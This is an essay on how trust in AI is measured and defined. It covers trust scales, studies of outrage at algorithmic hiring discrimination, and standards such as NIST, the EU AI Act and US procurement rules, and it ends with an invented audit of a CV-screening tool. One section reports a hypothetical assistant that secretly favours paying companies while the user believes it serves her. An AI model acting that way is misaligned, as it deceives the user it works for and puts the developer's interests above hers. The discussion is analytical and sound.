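Performance trust is confidence that a system is capable and dependable, and moral trust is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. *MDMT* (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust) by Ullman and Malle (2019) presents a questionnaire that scores the two separately. They designed it for robots, though researchers can also use it for people. Respondents rate the robot from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very") on 16 items.

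| Kind of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | Reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
| Performance | Capable | Capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | Ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |
| Moral | Sincere | Sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |

A later version of the scale replaces the "sincere" subscale with a "transparent" one and adds a fifth subscale for benevolence. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists this version in full. One of the new items is "has goodwill". Baier thought trust relies on goodwill, and Ryan says AI lacks it.

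An applicant who knows that a screening system takes ten points off every woman's CV might give it 7 for "predictable" and "consistent" but 1 for "ethical" and "principled". Averaging all her answers would make her look lukewarm, when she has two firm and opposite opinions.

Respondents can also tick "does not fit" for any item, so they don't have to rate a machine on a trait, such as sincerity, that they think doesn't apply to it. But researchers treat those answers as missing. If half the respondents tick "does not fit" because they think a machine can't be ethical or unethical, the moral trust score is based only on the other half.

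In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), the same two psychologists tested whether the subscales measure different things. They divided 798 people among 32 conditions, about 25 in each. Each condition paired one of four scenarios with a gain or loss in one of the four qualities. Scores on each subscale reflected the change it was meant to measure, but the results fit two broad dimensions better than four, one combining reliable with capable and the other ethical with sincere.

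A much smaller experiment in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) suggests that people's moral trust in a robot can fall without their performance trust falling too. After a small humanoid robot did something meant to violate people's trust, their moral trust dropped (p = 0.003), but the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Technical problems forced the researchers to discard data from 10 of the 24 participants, and with only 14 left, the second result is poor evidence that performance trust stayed the same.

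Moral trust is a predictive expectation, though it is easy to mistake for a normative one. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues say that trust of every kind is an expectation that the other party is reliable, competent, sincere or ethical, and that it can turn out to be misplaced. All of these expectations are therefore predictive. The applicant who gives the screening system 1 for "ethical" is predicting that it will treat women unfairly. Her rating doesn't show whether she thinks it ought to treat them fairly, and she may well demand fairness more strongly than someone who gave it a 7.

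### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of this research builds on a model of trust in organisations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. It depends on that party's perceived ability, benevolence (roughly, good intentions towards the person who trusts) and integrity (roughly, adherence to acceptable principles). These perceptions lead to an attitude of trust, which may lead to behaviour such as following a recommendation.

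Researchers later adapted the model to machines, replacing the three qualities with performance, purpose and process. This can lose some of the original meaning. On one scale that Everett and colleagues examine, an item about purpose measures whether people think the system is programmed specifically for its task. The tool that copied biased recruiters would score highly on that item, though people wouldn't call it benevolent. Another widely used scale combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score, so a rise in the score could reflect a change in either belief.

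When researchers measure perceived performance and perceived morality separately, both correlate with trust, but their importance depends on the system. In one study of 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, while morality was stronger for autonomous killer drones. These studies show only correlations, and someone who already likes a system may rate it highly on every item.

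In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's 2025 survey of 48,340 people around the world, respondents had more confidence in AI systems' technical ability than in their safety and ethics. According to Everett and colleagues, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resources. In a separate survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, people feared AI more when the abilities they expected it to have didn't match the ones an occupation requires.

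National averages also vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, a systematic review found that they ranged from 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Some of this variation may come from how researchers chose their samples or how people in different countries use rating scales.

Low confidence in AI's ethics could mean that people think AI systems behave badly, or that they hold these systems to a high standard. For example, two people might read that a hiring system interviews 50 percent of male applicants and 47 percent of equally qualified female applicants. If only one can tolerate a gap of that size, they may report very different confidence in the system even though they expect the same behaviour from it. Researchers can't distinguish between these respondents if they ask only about confidence.

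### Trusting and relying

People's behaviour often doesn't match the trust they report. Some say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. Others say they don't trust a system but use it anyway. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

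This second pattern can be rational, since people can rely on something they don't trust, as an applicant may with a screening system. Everett and colleagues therefore warn policymakers not to treat the use of AI as evidence that the public trusts or accepts it.

A recruiter has more choice about whether to follow the system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes two opposite mistakes: automation bias, the excessive reliance that Nickel warned about, and algorithm aversion, abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors. Aversion is unlikely to protect applicants from discrimination, because a recruiter can seldom see discrimination in a single recommendation.

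Self-interest may also keep people from objecting. Everett and colleagues report that people are less likely to consider an AI system immoral or unjust when its unfair decision benefits them. In another experiment, people were more likely to be dishonest in a die-rolling task if they could delegate it to an opaque algorithm. A recruiter might likewise excuse a biased system that saves them hours of reading.

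In a direct test, researchers would give recruiters a system's recommendations, tell half of them that an audit had found the system biased against women, and count how often each half followed the recommendations. If both halves followed them equally often, hearing about the audit would have made no difference to how much the recruiters relied on the system. But this wouldn't show that they approved of the bias, because some might think the system ought to be fair and still follow it because their manager expects them to.

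### Less anger at an algorithm than at a person

Anger at a breach is better evidence of a normative expectation, because people are seldom angry about behaviour they think is permissible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of reactions to sex discrimination in hiring. In the first two, Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because women got lower ratings than men in the first stage of screening. Some read that a human resources specialist had given the ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm had.

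| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Algorithm | Human | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It discriminated against women (230 people) | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
| It was objective (same 230 people) | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| It was prejudiced (same 230 people) | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| It was prejudiced (770 people) | 59 | 75 | 0.58 |
| Outrage at its actions (same 770 people) | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If outrage followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.42 would mean that about 62 percent of the time, a random person who had read about the human was angrier than one who had read about the algorithm. The difference is real but modest, and people who had read about the algorithm were still fairly angry.

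The outrage study found no statistically significant difference among its first 240 participants (p = 0.098), so Bigman and colleagues registered a plan to recruit more. Extending a study after a nearly significant result raises the risk of a false positive. But they found the effect in five further experiments, which covered race and age as well as sex, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the effect among the general public is probably nearer the bottom of that range.

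Bigman and colleagues think people are less angry at an algorithm because they see it as less prejudiced. The difference in outrage disappeared once they adjusted for perceived prejudice. This is suggestive, but participants answered the questions about prejudice just before the ones about outrage, so one set of answers may have influenced the other. Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied who made the algorithm. People were more outraged if its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices.

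Participants mostly agreed that the algorithm had discriminated, so they apparently still thought it had breached a norm. They were less angry at the algorithm, which is defensible because it has no motives. But they were also less willing to hold the company responsible and less likely to find it legally liable. That is harder to defend, because in both versions the company chose how to screen applicants and the same women lost their chance of a job. If the law treats intentional discrimination more severely, that could justify a different legal claim or a smaller penalty, but the company would still be just as responsible for checking its results.

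Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, compared a biased algorithm with a fair one rather than with a person. In the first of three experiments, 113 British participants read about a company choosing between two hiring systems. One was very good at picking out suitable CVs but favoured men over equally skilled women. The other was less accurate but gave both sexes an equal chance.

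Participants felt more anger, contempt and disgust when the company chose the accurate system than when it chose the fair one (an average of 2.6 versus 1.7 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.60). They felt more gratitude and admiration when it chose the fair system (2.3 versus 1.7, d = 0.49). People therefore object to companies that accept bias in return for accuracy, though participants' feelings were mild in every condition.

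In the pretest for this experiment, a separate group of 55 people rated the biased system 6.1 out of 7 for accuracy and 1.6 for fairness, and the fair system 3.0 for accuracy and 6.4 for fairness. They readily saw one system as both accurate and unfair.

Approval of the fair algorithm depended on how much accuracy it gave up. The third experiment compared a biased algorithm that was 100 percent accurate with fair ones that were 90 and 60 percent accurate. But these stories present the trade-off as a fact, so they can't show how people would react if they suspected the company could have found a better system. Some participants may also have wondered how a system that ranks women below equally skilled men could be 100 percent accurate at judging skills.

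### What people consider appropriate for a language model

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked people about norms directly, using the Dictator Game, in which one player divides £10 and the other has to accept the result. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK judged all 11 ways of dividing the money in whole pounds. Half judged them as a person's decisions, and the other half as the decisions of a language model to which a person had delegated the task. They rated each division on a scale from −1 ("very socially inappropriate") to 1 ("very socially appropriate").

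Participants could earn an extra 50p if their answer about a randomly chosen split matched the most common answer. The bonus encouraged them to report what they thought others considered appropriate, whatever their own opinion. This is a good way to find out whether people recognise a common standard, but it may not identify people who know the standard but reject it.

Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice for both the person and the model, but they judged 8 of the 11 splits less appropriate when the model made them. The drop was larger for splits that favoured the divider (−0.16, on an effect size scale from −1 to 1) than for those that favoured the recipient (−0.05).

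Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be ungenerous when nobody can refuse its decision. But participants also marked down the model's equal split by 0.20 points, less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. A wish for more generosity alone does not easily explain why they also objected to gifts of £6 and £7. Some may have disliked leaving the decision to a machine at all.

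In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged the Ultimatum Game, in which one player makes an offer and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. They thought it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person. They rated rejecting a model's generous offers 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate than rejecting a person's, perhaps because generous offers were unfair to the person the model was acting for. When a model rejected an offer on someone's behalf, they judged it much as they would have judged a human.

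Judgements like these may not predict behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment in which people rejected low offers from an AI system more often than low offers from a human, and a 2003 experiment in which people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than from a computer. The games are also simpler than hiring. Everyone can see what an equal split of £10 is, but employers and applicants may disagree about what counts as treating two groups equally.

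A formula that economists use helps to explain how behaviour can change while a norm stays the same. Suppose someone has £10, gives away c and keeps x. Let c\* be the amount that the norm requires, and γ be how much she cares about the norm. If she gives less than the norm requires, her satisfaction is

u = x − γ(c\* − c)²

Since x is 10 − c, her most satisfying gift is c\* − 1/(2γ), if this isn't negative. If the norm is £5 and γ is 0.25, she gives £3. If γ falls to 0.125, she gives only £1, though she would still say that £5 is right. Niszczota and Antoniou found the same c\* for people and models. Experiments on how people treat machines suggest that γ can be lower when the other player is artificial.

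### Predicting machines and owing them something

In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. The first study in *Predicting the Machine* had 794 people play repeatedly with either human or AI players. Those who played with AI were less responsive to norms of cooperation. They also made larger errors, consistently in one direction, when they predicted what the other players would do.

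In the second study, with 314 people, describing the AI as intentional instead of mechanistic made predictions substantially more accurate and reduced the difference in cooperation. The description changed people's initial expectations but not how they learned from later rounds. The paper suggests that cooperation based on norms depends on predictability. This makes sense because people have good reason to hold back when they can't tell whether others will contribute.

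Another possible explanation is that calling an AI player intentional may make people feel that they owe it something, so they contribute more regardless of what they predict it will do. Researchers could test between the two explanations by describing the AI as a mere mechanism but giving participants an exact record of its past contributions. If cooperation still rose, better prediction would be the more likely cause.

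Other experiments suggest that a sense of obligation independently affects whether people cooperate with machines. Yasseri and colleagues report that people are more willing to exploit machine partners than human ones and feel less guilty about it. In a 2019 experiment, participants repeatedly played a game in which each side could cooperate or exploit the other, and the researchers sometimes misled them about whether their partner was a bot. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned that their partner was a bot. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

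This case clearly separates prediction from obligation, but the obligation is one that people might have towards machines. Someone who feels no duty to cooperate with a bot can consistently hold that an employer's software must not discriminate, because avoiding discrimination is a duty the employer owes to other people.

How people see a machine may also affect their willingness to risk relying on it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes a theory about betrayal aversion, the reluctance to risk being betrayed. According to the theory, the more an AI system seems to think and choose for itself, the worse its failures will feel. A name and a voice could therefore make a self-driving car seem more capable and benevolent but also make people more afraid that it will let them down. If a system seems to have little agency, people instead ask whether they can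 trust its designers.

The theory requires only that people feel an AI system could betray them, whether or not it really could. But no experiment yet supports it, and it doesn't fit easily with the public goods result, in which people cooperated more with a more intentional AI. One test would be to offer people the same chance of losing money through a random malfunction or through an AI system's choice. If they demanded better odds before accepting the risk from the AI's choice, that would be evidence of betrayal aversion.

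### When unequal accuracy seems fair

In a survey by Tong and colleagues, published in March 2026, people judged the fairness of systems that predict cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 percent accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78 percent accurate. Participants then rated three systems trained on both groups: one with 88 percent accuracy for everyone, one with 83 percent for everyone, and one that kept the original 88 and 78 percent.

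The survey was about groups with different base rates, but Tong and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in because they thought base rates would confuse people. A disease can be equally common in two groups and still be harder to detect in one of them, so the answers don't show directly what people think about unequal base rates.

When the separate models were equally accurate, or the question didn't mention their accuracy, participants preferred systems that treated the groups alike. When the accuracies differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the gap. They rated it clearly higher than the compromise of 83 percent for everyone, and there was weaker evidence that they also rated it higher than the system with 88 percent for everyone. Participants seemed less comfortable with the gap when the group with more accurate predictions also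 had more training data, and in those cases no system had a statistically significant lead.

It is strange to rate a gap as fairer than 88 percent for everyone, which would give patients of Race B better diagnoses without making diagnoses worse for patients of Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that the better system was possible. The sample was also unusual. Of the 380 people who started the survey, only 85 finished it and passed the checks on their answers, and most of those 85 were well educated and familiar with machine learning.

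Even a perfect sample would not show whether the participants were right. If their ratings decided what was fair, a hospital could make its system fairer just by telling people beforehand that it diagnoses one race less accurately. Public opinion should still carry some weight, because patients may avoid a system they think is unfair. Where reasonable standards of fairness conflict, as equal predictive value and equal error rates can, the public arguably should also have a say in which one a court or hospital uses. But a woman who loses an interview because of her sex has an equally valid complaint whether or not most people object.

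Opinion can also shift for reasons unrelated to fairness. Bigman and colleagues cite research showing that people judge common acts less harshly because they confuse what is usual with what is right. Tax evasion, for example, seems less wrong if everybody does it. If biased screening became routine, people might express less outrage in surveys even though the software rejected as many qualified women as before.

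## How standards for trustworthy AI combine reliability and fairness

Because public opinion about biased screening can shift, vendors and employers often look to written standards instead. In the best-known standards, the word "trustworthy" covers both reliability and fairness. These standards list the two as separate items but give little guidance on what to do about a system that has only one of them.

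### Three official lists

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group advising the European Commission, defines a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust, with none of these being enough without the others. The group also set out seven narrower requirements. One of them, "technical robustness and safety", includes reliability, which means working properly with a range of inputs in a range of situations. Another covers diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

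Under the guidelines, fairness partly means that people should be able to contest a bad decision and obtain redress. This suits a normative expectation, because someone who has suffered discrimination has a claim against somebody. But the guidelines deliberately leave out the "lawful" part, so an employer who followed them would have to look elsewhere to learn whether its hiring test was legal.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), describes seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. "Valid and reliable" is the base for the others, and NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Fair with harmful bias managed" is a separate characteristic.

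NIST defines a system as reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, but someone still has to decide what to require. It defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true", which could include ratings from managers who underrate women.

NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without intent to discriminate. In a CV-screening tool, systemic bias might come from a firm's hiring history, statistical bias from an unrepresentative sample of CVs, and human-cognitive bias from how a recruiter reads the scores. NIST adds that reducing these biases doesn't guarantee fairness, because a tool might make balanced predictions for different groups and still be unusable for some disabled applicants.

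NIST is less clear about how to combine the characteristics. It tells organisations to balance them against each other, but also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Suppose an employer gives a tool 95 out of 100 for reliability and 30 for fairness. Averaging the two gives 62.5, while the weakest-characteristic rule gives 30. NIST doesn't prescribe scores like these, and it leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. It also acknowledges that analysing trade-offs can't determine how to resolve them, because that depends on values. Two employers could therefore follow the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

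The EU's AI Act makes some of these standards legally binding. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include analysing CVs (Euronews, 2025). Article 10 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Article 15 separately requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

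A system can meet one of these duties and breach the other. The tool that copied biased recruiters did so accurately, but examining its training data would have revealed their bias. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, language models began to favour some groups when the prompt included details about the employer. An examination of the training data could easily miss that bias, but Article 9 also requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights.

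### When the AI Act applies to hiring tools

These duties do not yet bind the makers of hiring tools. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied to CV screening from August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

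Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one, on quality management, by October 2026. The law presumes that a provider who follows these standards complies with the duties they cover, so the people who write them will largely determine what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. Engineers are well placed to decide how to measure accuracy, but that expertise gives them no special authority to decide how large a gap in accuracy between women and men is tolerable.

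The amendments also extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This should make some audits easier, because missing data about who belongs to which group can block them, as in the Workday case. Applicants in the EU can still rely on ordinary discrimination law, which doesn't depend on the Act's timetable.

### A dispute about what counts as biased

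The European and NIST lists assume that developers should look for unfair differences between groups and reduce them. The US federal government has rejected part of that assumption. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", which it presents as a way to promote "trustworthy AI".

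The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order calls DEI an existential threat to reliable AI, and defines it to include discrimination by race or sex, but also the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

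Some of the order's examples would trouble people on both sides. One model made inaccurate pictures of popes and Vikings by changing their race or sex. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. Someone who believes in equal treatment could object to that without accepting the rest of the order.

The main disagreement is about cases in which the facts don't determine the right output. Suppose a user asks for 100 pictures of aerospace engineers. About 8 would show women if the model matched the American workforce that Danks and London described, and about 50 would if it matched women's share of the population. The order defines DEI to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation", so its supporters would probably object to a developer who deliberately raised the number from 8 to 50. A developer worried about stereotypes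 might think the change made the model fairer. Both would call their preferred model unbiased, and better statistics about engineers would not settle who is right.

The order also differs from discrimination law in its treatment of intention and disclosure. It forbids developers to encode partisan judgements "intentionally", and makes an exception for judgements that users ask for or can readily find out about. Disclosing a political slant is a reasonable remedy because users who know about it can allow for it. But disclosure does little for an applicant rejected because of her sex, and she loses the interview whether or not anyone intended the bias.

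*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the principles. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. These tests work much like audits with matching CVs, but a model could pass them and still treat job applicants unequally.

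Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism also applies to the EU, where the provider of a hiring tool generally checks its own compliance with the AI Act. Although a vendor knows its product best, it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable result.

By autumn 2026 federal agencies were using different wording. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing. The "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the final clause mostly drops that term and the ban on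 partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and stop using them at any time.

The GSA clause was due to take effect on 19 October. The next day, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official issued purchasing guidance that keeps both principles and describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. A vendor could therefore sell the same model to two agencies under contracts that describe the vendor's duties quite differently.

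NIST's list may change too. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) now carries a notice that it is being revised and that the White House, in a July 2025 plan, told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST narrowed its account of fairness, a tool that fell short of the old version might satisfy the new one without any change in how it treated applicants.

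### What is wrong with a list, and what is right with it

Lists like these can be criticized because nothing explains why their items belong together. Kelp and Simion try to explain this by appealing to a system's function, but the copying tool is a difficult case for their account. Without some explanation, it is hard to argue with a government that adds, removes or redefines an item.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU conflates the trustworthiness of a system with the acceptability of its risks. The wording of Article 9 supports them, since it requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", which involves comparing possible harms with benefits. Someone could reasonably accept a small risk of discrimination by a hiring system if the alternative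 was a recruiter with a worse record. An applicant who suffered that discrimination would still have a complaint, and she might have no reason to trust the people who had accepted the risk for her.

Regulators have to decide which products to allow, and no product is free of risk. That justifies using a test of acceptable risk, but not describing a system as trustworthy because it passes. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also doubt that the EU can engineer public trust this way, and warn that people may trust a system more or less than it deserves.

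According to *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, nobody has agreed on a definition of trustworthy AI because people start from conflicting worldviews. The paper describes four:

- Technocratic: trust is a matter of measurement.
- Relational: trust depends on agency and a social contract.
- Critical: questions about trust are also questions about power.
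- Pragmatic: trust comes from everyday checking.

Someone with the first worldview might ask for the screening tool's error rates, while someone with the second might ask what the employer owes applicants. A critic might ask who chose the error rates to publish, and a pragmatist might run a few CVs through the tool. These differences explain why people can all endorse "trustworthy AI" and then disagree about a particular system. This account may exaggerate how deeply they disagree, since people with any of these worldviews could agree that an applicant's name shouldn't affect her result.

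Research papers also often use the word "trustworthiness" while doing little to explain it. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the papers of two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to 2025. They found 241 that used the word, excluded 6 extended abstracts, and kept only 43 of the rest. To qualify, a paper had to contribute to understanding trustworthiness or discuss it as a main theme, and it could not be a literature review.

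The review concludes that research concentrates on technical attributes and pays less attention to how institutions and societies use AI. It counts fairness as a technical attribute, alongside reliability and robustness. This classification makes sense only if researchers use "fairness" to mean a statistic, such as the difference between two error rates. The review does not show that the two conferences neglect discrimination in general, because its search would have missed a paper about biased hiring tools that never used the word "trustworthiness".

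The best defence of checklists is that people can use them, including small firms that can't be expected to settle the philosophy of trust before they buy software. A buyer's survey of a house covers the roof, the wiring and the damp, and it is useful even though no theory unites them. The employer with the copying tool had never counted how many women it was interviewing, and a checklist that included "non-discrimination" might have prompted somebody to do so.

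This is a good defence against the complaint that lists lack a unifying reason, but only if people assess each item separately. A sensible house buyer would not accept dangerous wiring because the roof is sound. The thresholds in *Beyond the algorithm* prevent a strong result on one item from offsetting a failure on another.

### Competence and alignment

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, separate the parts in a different way. They ask when users are justified in trusting an AI assistant, and they apply two tests to both the assistant and its developer. Competence means having the ability to do what one is supposed to do. Alignment means fitting the user's values and interests. This gives four conditions:

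1. The assistant has the capabilities it is supposed to have.
2. The assistant is aligned with users' values and interests.
3. The developer is competent to build an assistant with those capabilities.
4. The developer has the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

One of their examples is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks it is choosing flights and hotels to suit her, but by design it favours companies that have paid for access. It might be excellent at making bookings and entirely predictable to its developer, so the failure is one of alignment. A medical assistant trained on an internet forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms could be misaligned by accident, giving advice that sounds convincing but is unsafe.

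Manzini and colleagues write that people who trust have "normative rather than predictive expectations". This seems too strong, because their competence condition is largely about predicting what an assistant will do. Tallant's view that trust combines both kinds of expectation fits their four conditions better.

Users need evidence from three levels to judge whether the conditions hold. The first is the design of the assistant, including tests of how people interact with it. The second is the developer's own practices, such as internal review and monitoring after release. The third is external governance, such as independent audits and regulation. Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, think the third level is necessary because a developer's commercial interests can conflict with those of its users.

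They also point out that evidence can partly replace trust. Patients who know nothing about a doctor's motives may still have confidence in her because of professional rules and certificates. This is probably the most a job applicant can hope for from an employer she has never met, since she can't judge the recruiters' goodwill but could read an independent audit.

The account has a gap when someone uses AI to make decisions about other people. A recruiter uses a CV-screening tool to assess applicants, who are not its users. If the recruiter preferred men, a capable tool that shared this preference would be aligned with its user. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that users' values may harm others and leave open whose values an assistant should follow. For a hiring tool, the answer must depend at least partly on what the employer owes applicants.

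### A two-part assessment of a CV-screening tool

An employer can assess reliability and non-discrimination separately, writing down in advance what would count as failing each. Suppose an employer wants to choose whom to interview using a vendor's screening tool, which is built on another company's language model. The figures below are invented, and the thresholds are examples that the employer would have to defend.

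| | Reliability | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | More than 75 percent of the people the tool recommends can do the job | Changing the name on a CV doesn't favour either sex, and qualified women and men are equally likely to be recommended unless the employer can justify the difference |
| Evidence | A work-sample test taken by 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, including people the tool would reject | An audit of 2,000 CVs with the employer's own prompt, plus the work-sample results for each sex |
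| Threshold | The whole 95 percent confidence interval is above 75 percent | For names, the interval includes zero and stays within 1.5 points of it; a clear gap between qualified women and men needs a justification |
| Who answers for failure | The vendor answers to the employer if the tool was used as specified | The employer answers to the applicants; the vendor may also have to answer |
| What failure calls for | A revised forecast, plus a remedy if the vendor promised the result | A remedy, plus a revised forecast if the employer expected the tool to pass |

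The employer chose the 75 percent threshold by deciding how many wasted interviews it would accept, and another employer might reasonably choose 60. The 1.5-point threshold only limits what the audit might miss, and doesn't entitle the employer to prefer men by 1.4 points.

Suppose the work-sample test gives these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants tested | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 200 | 200 |
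| Recommended and qualified | 150 | 130 |
| Recommended but unqualified | 40 | 30 |
| Recommended among all applicants | 38% | 32% |
| Qualified among those recommended | 79% | 81% |
| Recommended among the qualified | 75% | 65% |

The tool passes the first part. Of the 350 people it recommends, 280 are qualified, which is 80 percent, with a confidence interval of about 76 to 84 percent. It also satisfies the four-fifths rule, since it recommends 32 percent of women and 38 percent of men, a ratio of 84 percent. But a qualified woman is 10 percentage points less likely to be recommended than a qualified man, with an interval of about 1 to 19 points. The impossibility theorems don't make this gap unavoidable, because the same share of women and men are qualified.

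In the audit, the tool recommends only the copy with a man's name for 70 CVs and only the copy with a woman's name for 30. The difference is 2 points in favour of men, and the tool fails because the confidence interval, 1 to 3 points, excludes zero. If the audited CVs resemble those of real applicants, the name accounts for about 2 points of the 6-point gap between men's and women's overall recommendation rates. The other 4 must come mainly from something else in the CVs, such as breaks in employment. The employer should check whether that factor is only a proxy for sex.

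If the employer believed the vendor's assurance that the tool was fair, it should stop believing it. It should also offer a remedy to people the tool has already rejected. If the tool gives stable answers, the employer can resubmit every rejected CV under a name of the other sex and interview anyone whose result changes. Among 5,000 women and 5,000 men, it would find about 175 women and 75 men this way. The same rule applies to both sexes, so no one's score has to be adjusted by sex. This wouldn't help women who lost out because of employment gaps, but the employer could offer rejected applicants the work-sample test. For future applicants, it would need to change the tool or stop using it.

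If the employer kept the tool and the next audit found the same 2-point gap, the employer's forecast would have been correct and would need no revision, but the employer would owe a remedy to more people.

When an AI tool becomes less reliable, its user can sometimes respond just by revising a forecast. For example, if a vendor updates its hiring tool and the share of qualified people among those it recommends falls from 80 to 60 percent for both men and women, an employer that wants to find 40 qualified people should plan about 67 interviews instead of 50. If the vendor had only published its past results, the employer may have no other option except to look for a better tool. If the contract guaranteed at least 75 percent, the vendor also owes a repair or a refund.

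Manzini and colleagues warn that accountability can get lost when one company builds a model and another deploys it. This example involves three companies, and the one that built the language model could change it without the employer knowing. The employer can reduce this problem by stating in its contracts who must run each test, who must pay for a remedy and who must report changes. The new GSA clause gives contractors seven calendar days to tell the government about any material change that materially increases bias or makes a model less truthful or effective. A private employer could ask for the same notice, then repeat both parts of the assessment before using the changed tool on anyone's CV.
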